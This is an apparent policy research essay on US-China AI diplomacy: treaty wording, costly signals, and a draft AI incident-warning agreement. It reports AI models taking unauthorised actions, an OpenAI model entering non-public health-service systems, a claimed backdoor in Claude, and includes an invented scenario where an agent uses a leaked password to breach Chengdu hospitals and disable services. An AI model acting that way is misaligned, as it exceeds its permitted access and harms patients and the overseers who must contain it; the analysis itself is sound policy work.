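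A drone that chooses its own targets but obeys an order to return would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It would not meet all the Chinese paper's criteria for an unacceptable one. If the two governments agreed to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" without defining them, China could keep that drone and the United States could accuse China of breaking the agreement. China might also give up very little under such a ban, since few armies want a weapon they cannot stop.

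The meaning of "weapon" can also matter. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines a weapon as a device for killing the enemy's forces, destroying its facilities or defending against attack. It defines "weapons and equipment" more broadly, to include technical equipment used to support combat. A program that recommends targets to a general might belong only to the broader category, so whether a ban covers it could depend on which term the translator chose.

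Another ambiguity could affect limits on AI training. The Chinese word *jiqun* can refer to a group of linked AI servers or, in the phrase for swarm intelligence, to many simple units acting together. Tsinghua CISS covers both under one heading. A duty to report large AI *jiqun* would need a note saying that it covers data centres, not drone swarms.

Comparing definitions reveals differences without resolving them, so negotiators would still have to decide what to do about the drone that obeys a recall order.

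### Rewriting a clause

A Western sponsor might propose that "Responsible nations shall limit dangerous training," which is likely to offend because it doesn't say who decides which nations are responsible. The United States made a similar mistake in 2005, when Deputy Secretary of State Robert Zoellick urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. Chinese officials had no settled translation for "stakeholder", and some Chinese commentators objected that Washington was appointing itself the judge of China's conduct.

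The word "responsible" is not itself the problem. In its 2023 initiative, China asked all countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI. It used the word to describe how countries should behave, not to sort them into good and bad ones.

The sentence is also too vague for anyone to tell whether a redraft has weakened it. The sponsor should first make the duty specific:

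> Responsible nations shall not let any developer start a training run above the agreed size until independent testers have confirmed that the developer can shut the model down and keep it from escaping.

A careless redraft might use as many Chinese official phrases as possible:

> All countries should put people first, give equal weight to development and security and, in light of national conditions, promote risk testing so that AI remains safe and controllable.

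A Chinese official could accept this immediately, because it would not require China to do anything new. A better redraft borrows two ideas from the 2023 initiative, that AI should always remain under human control and that testing should depend on the level of risk, and leaves the duty alone:

> To ensure that AI always remains under human control, each party shall require testing according to the level of risk. It shall not let any developer start a training run above the agreed size until independent testers have confirmed that the developer can shut the model down and keep it from escaping.

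| Question | Specific original | Careless redraft | Better redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | "Responsible" nations | All countries | Every party |
| What triggers it? | A run above the agreed size | Nothing specific | A run above the agreed size |
| What must the government do? | Stop the run until the developer passes | "Promote" testing | Stop the run until the developer passes |
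| Who decides whether the developer has passed? | Independent testers | Nobody | Independent testers |
| Is there an exception? | No | "National conditions" | No |

The better redraft is slightly stronger than the original, since a government that signs it cannot later argue over whether it counts as responsible.

Translation could still weaken the duty. Chinese drafters often use *ying* for both "shall" in a treaty and "should" in a political declaration, so the Chinese text needs to make clear that the duty is binding. The two sides might also read "independent" differently. Chinese officials might regard CAICT, the think tank linked to the industry ministry, as independent because no AI company controls it, while Americans might not accept a tester linked to a government that wants its companies to succeed. One precaution is to have a translator who has not seen the English translate the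 Chinese back into English, and then to fill in the table again from that translation.

The two sides can also test the clause on examples. If a Chinese company trains a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, it is unclear whether China has let it start the run. The original has the same gap. The sponsor could close it by adding "wherever the computers are", but that would change the clause's substance, and Malaysia might want to be consulted.

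China has endorsed the purpose of the redrafted clause and the idea of testing by risk level, but not a ban on starting a training run. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, may have come closest when he said before the May 2026 summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". A sponsor can quote him in support of testing before training, though an ambassador's metaphor does not commit his government. The familiar language lets a Chinese supporter defend the clause as an application of existing policy, but the clause would be just as demanding, and the agreed size would still determine which country it restricted more.

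### When borrowed words cause trouble

Two governments can use the same words and still disagree. China and the United States both endorsed "strategic stability" in 2026 but define it differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*. American arms controllers usually use the phrase to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, whereas Xi and his officials apply it to the whole U.S.-China relationship.

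Even "human control" may not mean the same thing to everyone. In November, Bessent spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats have long resisted a requirement for "meaningful human control". An officer can exercise judgment when he sends out a drone, even if he cannot control it afterwards. Bessent may not have intended this distinction, but a drafter should not assume that judgment and control are the same duty.

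Some Chinese phrases also have political associations that Western governments reject. In 2020 Britain, on behalf of the United States, India and others, objected to a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. The draft referred to a shared vision of a common future, which they thought resembled a Communist Party slogan, "a community with a shared future for mankind". Diplomats replaced the phrase with one about present and future generations, and the General Assembly adopted the declaration.

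Citing a whole document is riskier than borrowing a phrase from it. In the 2023 initiative, China also opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which plainly refers to export controls. An American government that endorsed the initiative for its language on human control would be criticising its own policy. It could instead use the words "always under human control" without citing the initiative, or rely on texts that both governments have supported, such as the two UN resolutions of 2024.

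Better wording also cannot make a one-sided duty fair. If a sponsor wrote, "For the sake of common development, all countries shall keep their training compute at its present level," a Chinese negotiator would still see that the freeze preserved the American lead. Using China's own slogans might even make the proposal more insulting, because it would suggest that the sponsor expected nobody in Beijing to notice.

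### How much does wording matter?

The naming case shows that two governments can tolerate different words for the same thing. Both sides wanted the dialogue, so the case does not show that different words would have made the agreement fail. The UN declaration is better evidence that wording can affect whether governments agree, because the objectors identified a specific phrase and accepted the text after diplomats changed that phrase. But the declaration was ceremonial and required little of anyone, and the objectors were mostly Western.

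Bessent's tone may have helped to restart the talks in May 2026, but he was also asking for less than the Americans did in Geneva, so the case is weak evidence about wording. A researcher could better isolate the effect of wording by giving the original clause to one group of Chinese experts and the better redraft to another.

A Cold War experiment suggests that who sponsors a proposal can affect how people judge it, even when the words stay the same. In 1986 the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked Americans about a nuclear disarmament plan that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to neutral analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

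These were members of the American public. Chinese officials would read a proposal more closely and have expert advice. But if they react similarly, finding a different person to propose the idea may help a sponsor more than spending months choosing acceptable words.

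## What could Western governments do to show that containment is not the aim?

If Chinese officials judge a plan by who sponsors it, careful wording will do little to help a Western government persuade them. To convince them that it is worried about AI itself, the government has to do something that a government seeking containment would refuse to do. Political scientists have studied this problem since the Cold War, mostly in relation to weapons.

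### How an action can reveal an aim

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. Two states that want only security can still end up in an arms race. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when states could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Frontier AI is close to that worst case, since the same model can find a power grid's weaknesses for the grid's owner or for an attacker.

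A state can try to escape the dilemma by sending a costly signal. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they take an action that is costly at the time, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a public commitment that their own voters would punish them for breaking. In 2023 CSET applied these ideas to AI and discussed two more kinds of cost. Installment costs come later, such as the cost of continuing to account for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs come first, but the sender can recover them through its later actions.

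A large sacrifice can show that a government's threat is serious, but not that the government is harmless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a state that expects AI to let it dominate its rivals. Such a state has even more to gain from calming those rivals in the meantime than an honest one does, so it would make the same sacrifice just as readily. If Washington burned ten billion dollars to prove its goodwill, Chinese officials would learn very little. An action is informative only if a government that wanted containment would find the sacrifice too great.

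Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the American government wants only to reduce risk, and a 70 percent chance that it wants containment. The American government then does something that 80 percent of governments that want only to reduce risk would do, but only 10 percent of governments that want containment would.

| Out of 100 possible governments | Want only risk reduction (30) | Want containment (70) | Chance that the sender is sincere |
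|---|---|---|---|
| Take the costly action | 24 | 7 | 24 of 31, or 0.77 |
| Do not take it | 6 | 63 | 6 of 69, or 0.09 |
| Make a speech that 90 percent of both kinds would make | 27 | 63 | 27 of 90, or 0.30 |

A government could give the speech just as easily whether or not it was sincere, so the speech doesn't change the official's belief. The second row is less comfortable for Western governments, because a government that doesn't take an action widely known to be available gives the official reason to trust it less than before.

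Whether 0.77 is enough depends on what the official would risk by cooperating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled two states that are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned a version of his model into a game. A trustworthy player gets 2 points if both players cooperate, 1 if it cheats a cooperative partner and 0 if neither cooperates, and it loses 1 if its partner cheats. An untrustworthy player gets 2 points for cheating and only 1 for mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, a trustworthy player should cooperate in a single round only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be trustworthy. The Chinese official is below that threshold after the speech and well above it after the costly action.

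Kydd's solution is to play a first round for lower stakes. If the stakes are too low, an untrustworthy player will cooperate and wait for a bigger gain later, and if they are too high, even a trustworthy player will be afraid to start. There is always a range of stakes in between at which only trustworthy players cooperate, because both kinds lose equally when a partner cheats them, but only the untrustworthy kind gives up a gain by not cheating.

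The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more practical approach in 1962. One side would announce a series of small conciliatory steps and carry out each one on schedule. It would invite its rival to respond in kind without insisting on it, and would always keep enough strength to defend itself. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and the two governments signed the test ban within two months. The Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both of them badly, however, so the speech may not deserve much of the credit. Kydd's model also suggests a change to Osgood's advice, because a step can be too small to reveal anything.

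### Why reassurance often fails

When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, medium stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted. But the players cooperated less often than the model predicted, especially when they distrusted each other at the start, and even the best signals left them with considerable doubt. Officials have more time and better advice than laboratory subjects, but they also have more to lose.

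Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons why it is harder to reassure a rival than to threaten one, and all three apply to AI. First, a state that expects to grow stronger may behave well only until it does. Chinese officials can reasonably wonder whether American restraint would survive a large American lead in AI, and American officials can wonder the same about China. Second, reassuring a rival usually makes even a sincere state more vulnerable, so sincere states hesitate and look like insincere ones. Third, the rival may not know what motivated a friendly act. When Washington approved sales of H200 chips to China and took a share of the proceeds, it might have wanted money, market share or better relations, so the sales were weak evidence of its aims on AI risk.

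Governments also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The Chinese official trusts a successor he knows nothing about at 0.30. If there is an even chance that such a successor will be in office when the promise matters, the official's trust falls from 0.77 to about 0.54, barely enough to justify cooperating in the game. The worry is realistic, because The Business Times' *Trump, weakened by midterms, needs a win when he meets Xi* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing know Trump's successor could be tougher on China.

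Western governments may find it hardest to reassure the Chinese officials who are most suspicious of them. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment, found that Americans took another country's aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but were sceptical of friendlier signals. *The Price of Peace*, a study of American attitudes to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, found that costly signals mostly persuaded people who were already less suspicious. If Chinese officials react similarly, one new restriction could undo several conciliatory steps.

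### Six actions compared

The six actions below differ in how much a government seeking containment would lose by taking them, and in how much harm they could do if China took advantage of them.

| Action | Would a containing government avoid it? | Can Chinese officials see it? | How easily could it be undone? | Danger if China exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit one's own laboratories first | Yes, if the limits slow the frontier | They can see the rule, but not everything inside the laboratories | Easily, if it is only an executive order | Loss of part of the lead |
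| Publish one's own AI incidents | Slightly | Yes | Past reports cannot be recalled, but new ones could stop | Low, with careful editing |
| Admit Chinese experts to evaluations | Yes | Yes, at first hand | Easily, though the experts keep what they learned | Moderate, but high for biological tests |
| Stop talking about a permanent lead | No | Yes | In one speech | None |
| Ease or narrow chip controls | Very probably | Mostly | The rule easily, delivered chips not at all | High |
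| Put duties on one's own developers into law | Yes, if the duties slow the frontier | Yes | With difficulty | Loss of part of the lead, which is slow to correct |

Dropping the language about a permanent lead is worth doing because it is easy, but a government pursuing containment could do it just as easily. Publishing AI incidents is slightly better evidence, because a government that wanted to portray American laboratories as careful and China's as reckless would prefer to keep American accidents quiet. Even so, publication mainly shows that a government is honest about accidents, which is better evidence that it would comply with an agreement than that it isn't seeking containment.

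The more a government's limits slow its own laboratories, the more Chinese officials can learn from them about its aims. According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent. With a lead that small, a government that cared mainly about staying ahead would be very unlikely to slow down unilaterally, so Chinese officials would learn a lot from a unilateral slowdown. The small lead would also make such a slowdown more dangerous. A limit on releasing models would be much weaker evidence than a limit on training them, since laboratories could keep improving their models in private.

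Western governments could invite Chinese experts to take part in AI evaluations, where they would see how the test worked and how the model performed. A government that wanted to hide its capabilities from China would not allow this. A joint exercise on an open-weight model would be a safe start, but a government pursuing containment would give up little by agreeing to it, so later exercises on an American company's closed model should impress Chinese officials more.

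Easing chip controls would be the most persuasive action, because a government seeking to contain China would value those controls most. It is also the action the United States could regret most. A narrower step would be to publish the conditions for ending a particular control, and then end it when China met them. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested on Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Easing controls that late would be less persuasive, because a government that wanted to keep China permanently behind could make the same offer.

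A law imposes a real burden and is harder for a new president to undo. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but he could not have repealed an act of Congress by himself. He could still have enforced it weakly. A law can also make acting alone less risky by letting the government suspend its requirements if a rival races ahead, though Chinese officials would want to know who decides when that has happened.

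Governments without frontier laboratories have less to offer. Since August 2025, the European Union has imposed legal duties on the developers of the largest general-purpose models, which shows that one law can cover American, European and Chinese companies alike. But the EU has few such developers of its own, so it gave up little by passing the law. Britain could offer more by inviting Chinese experts to work with its AI Security Institute. The Netherlands could explain what would lead it to relax its controls on chipmaking machines.

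The best ways to show that containment is not the aim seem to be joint evaluations that grow more demanding and a law that slows American laboratories. A government trying to contain China would find both unattractive, and neither would supply China with chips.

### Do the laboratories' pauses count?

American AI companies have already taken steps that look like costly signals. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training, after its model Claude took unauthorised actions. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which it runs its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused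 some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models again in September and later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

The largest step came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if its security and alignment work was not ready. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, but that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work. The company also began testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build better ones.

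Before the November delay, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* argued that if a company truly believed in slowing down, "its behavior would match". That is the right test, and the newspaper found that Anthropic failed it, citing the company's plans to sell shares and its commitments to buy computing power, including more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. But the newspaper also repeated a report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its work, although Anthropic had disclosed its pause at the start of that month. Whether the newspaper had not heard about the pause or chose to leave it out, the pause did not work as a signal there.

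Chinese media disagreed about the November delay. The technology site ifanr, in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), thought the delay was clearly expensive for a company competing with OpenAI and Google. A business newspaper, 21st Century Business Herald, asked in a headline whether the two American companies were avoiding an emergency or pursuing monopoly profits. InfoQ's Chinese edition reported that few people were convinced, and cited an online user who thought neither company wanted to compete with Google, open-source developers or China until it had federal protection. All three are commercial outlets, so their coverage doesn't show what Chinese officials think.

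Even a reader who thought the delay was sincere would learn little from it about the American government. The government did not order it, and CSET warned that companies' incentives may differ from those of the states where they are based. The delay was also compatible with containment. One of its purposes was to make Anthropic's model weights harder to steal, including by Chinese developers, and Amodei announced it in the essay that called for keeping export controls. If an American laboratory would pause in 40 percent of cases when its government wanted only risk reduction, and in 35 percent when its government wanted containment, a pause would raise the probability that the Chinese official in the example assigns to the risk-reduction motive from 0.30 to 0.33.

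Some Chinese readers may not clearly separate companies from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players at the board game Go, as part of American state power. Such readers might give a company's pause more weight, but they might also suspect that one company had slowed down for show while others carried on.

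The American government could make the pauses better evidence that containment is not the aim by requiring them of every company. Amodei proposes a federal law that would let regulators stop the training of a frontier model. For an initial 60 to 90 days, it would also bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. That is several times longer than the wait Anthropic is trying out on itself. A government whose main aim was to stay ahead of China would be very reluctant to pass such a law.

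### Two audiences

Any American president who wants to reassure Beijing is also speaking to voters, Congress and his own officials, and Trump has mostly addressed this domestic audience. In September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and he rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. When he and Xi agreed that month to set up the incident channel, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These statements gave Beijing reason to doubt his promise of "joint guardrails" in November.

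Divisions in Trump's cabinet make his intentions harder to read. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, was slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips. When reporters asked Trump about these divisions on 16 November, the day his government announced the new chip rule, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." If different officials control different policies, a Chinese observer may learn from a new policy only which official won the latest dispute. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that these divisions gave Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with Trump, whom she called "Xi's best option". Chinese officials may therefore trust a president's goodwill but have little confidence in his government.

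A signal can be more convincing to a foreign government if it offends people at home. *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, proposes that foreign officials believe a signal when the leaders who send it risk their own political position. By that standard, Trump would send a powerful signal by signing limits on American laboratories after calling efforts to slow AI a conspiracy. But leaders who have just lost an election may be unwilling to take more risks.

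The Democrats won at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate in the November midterms, The Business Times reported, and will take control of both chambers in January. CNA's *How Nvidia scandal, US midterm losses could affect Trump’s hand with Xi* quotes Dexter Tiff Roberts of the Atlantic Council, who doubted that Trump could still make deals on China as freely as before, although another analyst thought the result had not changed his leverage. CNN reported that the Democrats, too, want tighter export controls after the Nvidia affair, so easing the chip rules would be hard for Trump or anyone else.

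A law on American laboratories might do better, because legislators could support it to protect their own voters without mentioning China. It would still signal that containment is not the aim if it caused a real slowdown, because a government trying to contain China would dislike that however popular it was. Divided government could even help, since a law that a Republican president and a Democratic Congress both accepted would be more likely to survive the next election. Opponents would still say that the law handed the lead to China, and because the lead is so small, their objection would have some merit.

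Leaders sometimes make a concession to a foreign government and hide it from voters at home. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey and insisted that Moscow keep the promise secret. The missiles were gone by the following spring, as the Soviet government could see, but American voters did not learn of the bargain for years. A similar promise to relax export controls on chips would be very difficult to hide, because companies would notice the new licences within weeks. If Congress felt deceived, it might restore the controls by law.

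### What could China do, and is trust necessary?

Chinese officials face a similar distrust, since many Americans suspect that China talks about AI safety to slow the United States and catch up. Beijing can test its own options the same way, by asking which of them a government that cared only about winning would refuse.

The Chinese government could make a persuasive case by stopping a Chinese company from releasing an open-weight model that had failed a safety test, because Xi has publicly committed to open-source AI. It would also help to publish serious incidents at Chinese laboratories and invite foreign experts to evaluate a Chinese model before its release. China's main framework for AI safety is non-binding, so turning part of it into law would show that the government was prepared to slow its own companies. A less demanding step would be to publish the clear agenda for the AI dialogue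 that Xiao Qian finds missing, since American officials might at least find it easier to believe in an aim that China had stated.

Xiao doubts that the two governments need to resolve their distrust before starting a dialogue. In her September 2026 article, she describes each side's actions as feeding the other's suspicion. For example, Washington examined Chinese robots and AI models for security risks, while a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba banned the model internally. She thinks a dialogue can manage dangers that both countries face, though she does not expect it to end their competition.

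She divides the work into three parts. Preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals offers the clearest chance of early cooperation. A joint technical group could meet regularly to compare methods of testing and classifying the risks of frontier model failures. Social issues, such as protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change, are the least sensitive, and she thinks the two governments could most easily show goodwill there. She also points to an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies and universities know most about the risks, while officials have the power to act, so each government needs better links with its own experts as well as with the other government.

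The argument is sound for measures that help each side whatever the other intends. If criminals are using an AI model to attack hospitals, a warning from a rival is useful, and the recipient can check it without having to judge the rival's motives. Cooperation on protecting children may be too easy to show that containment is not the aim, because a government bent on containment would also gladly take part. It could still give officials practice in working together.

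Even Xiao thinks some trust is necessary. She writes that progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", which a restriction like the November chip rule can easily damage. Her proposals also leave out limits on training, which would require each government to give something up before it could be sure the other had done the same.

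## How would these choices combine in an incident-warning agreement?

An incident channel could work while the two governments still distrust each other. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set one up, but their governments have published almost nothing about how it would operate.

### What is still undecided

Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House promised a channel for incidents without saying what would count as an incident. One investor asked whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security.

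In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each government should be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, EconoTimes reported. Read literally, his statement doesn't cover a government that catches the other country's model misbehaving. Neither government has said publicly who would receive a warning, what it must contain or what the recipient should do next.

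### What experts propose

Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning was an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources without permission. He said both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

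An incident can meet one of these thresholds but not the other. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, but the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, an agreement with Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, while one with Chan's probably would not have.

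Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The distinction matters because an attack, unlike an accident, may call for retaliation, but in the first hours nobody may know which has happened. The researcher Christopher LaRoche noted that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

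The most detailed public design is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They propose a voluntary channel for civilian agencies to exchange technical facts but not accusations. It would cover sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. On the American side, they suggest the State Department, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. The Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China. A separate proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add regular meetings to agree on definitions and review past incidents.

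### Why governments used some warning systems and ignored others

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They made the same promise about unidentified objects detected by their early warning systems, according to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament. A government could therefore report something before identifying it. Both sides feared that the other would mistake an accident for an attack, and neither had to reveal how its weapons worked.

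Later the superpowers gave this work to permanent offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Under a 1988 agreement published by the Federation of American Scientists, they used the centers to give each other advance notice of missile launches, and these routine notices kept the staff in practice. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) proposes an AI version of the 1971 agreement, partly because it would not immediately raise export controls. Ruhl is also open to advance notice of major training runs, but those notices would reveal commercial plans and reopen the argument about compute.

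The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents followed a failure to warn. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months later. It requires a country to report a radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety, including the time, place and nature of the accident. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, which made the convention easier for the nuclear powers to accept.

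Japan informed the International Atomic Energy Agency of the Fukushima accident on the day it began in March 2011. Japan needed help and could hardly have hidden the accident. But in the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident. The evidence pointed to the southern Urals, though Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to be dangerous, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report. Hiding an AI incident would often be easier, because an AI agent can work through rented servers in several countries and leaves no fallout for other countries to detect.

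US–China lines have a worse record. Under the two countries' 2008 agreement on a defence telephone link, one side requests a call and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). A former Pentagon official who negotiated the link said that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but when the subject was sensitive they promised to check with their leaders and "nothing would happen". When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in 2009, nobody answered the phone, and military officials did not talk until about 24 hours later. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

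Freeman and McFarland explain in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that Beijing sees hotlines as a way to make risky American military activity near China feel safer. Chinese officials also cannot respond until their leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days. Pacific Forum (2022) adds that senior officers may speak to foreign militaries in a crisis only after Party leaders have approved their talking points.

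The line did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese leaders feared that Trump would attack before the American election, and General Mark Milley used it to tell his counterpart that no attack was coming. China took that call because it badly wanted the information. In most of the failures, the caller was offering to explain something China had already decided to protest. A warning is therefore more likely to get an answer if it contains something useful, such as how to stop the damage.

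### A draft agreement

The draft below uses "AI system" for anything that American documents call SI.

1. To help ensure that AI always remains under human control, each country shall warn the other when an AI system run from its territory or by its companies may be causing serious harm in the other country.
2. Serious harm means death or serious injury, the loss of a hospital, power, water or emergency service for more than an hour, or damage above an agreed sum. Any intrusion into a nuclear command system also counts.
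3. The government shall send its first warning within two hours of learning about the incident, even if it does not know the cause. The warning shall say when the incident began, what it affects, whether it is continuing and how to stop it, if anyone knows.
4. The warning need not name the developer or describe the model's weights, design, training or abilities.
5. The recipient shall acknowledge the warning within 15 minutes. Doing so does not mean that it accepts the sender's account.
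6. Either country may ask whether an incident comes from the other. The other shall reply within two hours, and may reply that it does not yet know.
7. Neither country shall use a warning or a reply as grounds for sanctions, export restrictions or prosecution. Each may still act on evidence it obtained independently.
8. Each country shall require its AI companies to report such incidents to a civilian office that has technical staff on duty at all hours. The two offices shall exchange a test message every day and stay open during disputes.

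The draft gives both countries the same duties because each can warn the other without giving up any capability. Elmgren and Koh prefer a voluntary channel, which would be easier to agree on. But the other side can't infer anything from silence on a voluntary channel, whereas under the draft a government that knew about an incident and kept quiet would have broken its commitment. The difference is modest, since the draft has no penalty for silence.

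The harm threshold follows Chan, with the nuclear exception that Sisson's concern suggests. A trigger based on unauthorised access would give earlier warnings but also many more of them, and most would embarrass a company without helping the recipient. Governments could still choose to report lesser incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats how far a danger has materialised as a separate design choice, and a later version of the agreement could extend the duty to near misses.

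The offices would exchange text, as Washington and Moscow did on their first hotline. The fifth term relies on Ruhl's suggestion, which Freeman and McFarland cite, that a text system could let a junior official confirm receipt without giving a formal reply. China's leaders would have to authorise the duty staff in advance, because officials who talk to a foreign government on their own initiative may face accusations of foreign influence.

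The limits on disclosure and the ban on sanctions protect the sender. Without them, an American company might say nothing for fear of giving its secrets to a rival, and a Chinese company might say nothing for fear of losing the chips it rents. The seventh term does not grant immunity. American investigators who already suspected a smuggler could continue their investigation, but they would have to show that their evidence did not come from the warning.

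The draft has no neutral secretariat. The 1986 convention uses an international agency because an accident may affect dozens of countries, but between two countries a third office would add a delay and another place for secrets to leak. It would also provoke Washington. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China might not mind going without a secretariat, since it usually prefers to send serious crisis messages through private, direct, bilateral channels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2024). A secretariat would be more useful after an incident, if the two countries' experts disagreed about what had happened.

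The first term takes "human control" from language both governments already use. The phrase appears only in the statement of purpose, so a dispute about its meaning would not affect when a government has to send a warning.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

In this example, an American company is training an agent to collect medical images. The agent finds a leaked password and uses it to enter a hospital network in Chengdu.

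| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the network. It is 2 a.m. in Chengdu and 10 a.m. the previous day in California. |
| 2 | The agent shuts down other programs to free computing power. Fourteen hospitals lose access to test results, and some turn ambulances away. |
| 3 | The hospitals have been without the service for an hour, which meets the threshold. Engineers trace the traffic to rented servers, some of them American, and call the Chinese office. |
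| 4 | The Chinese office asks whether the incident comes from the United States and lists the servers' addresses. The American office acknowledges within minutes and contacts the main AI companies. |
| 6 | The American office replies that it does not yet know. |
| 7 | One company recognises an address, stops the agent and reports to the American office. |
| 8 | The American office sends a warning. It says that the agent has stopped but left behind a program that will shut the system down again, and explains how to remove it. |
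| 9 | Chinese engineers try the instructions on one isolated computer, and they work. |
| 14 | Most of the hospitals are running normally. |
| 30 | Technical staff from both offices discuss what happened, without naming the company. |

If the United States had requested a call on the defence telephone link at hour 4, China could have waited until hour 52 or later to respond. Without any line, Chinese security officials would have spent the morning looking at closed emergency departments and American servers, with nobody to ask about them.

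The warning at hour 8 cannot prove that the United States was not attacking, since an attacker could give the same account. But an attacker who sends working instructions for ending the damage gives up the attack, so the instructions make the warning more credible. They are less convincing if the real aim was to copy patient records, because the agent could have finished copying them by then. Chinese investigators would be sensible to accept the help and keep investigating.

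### Where it could still fail

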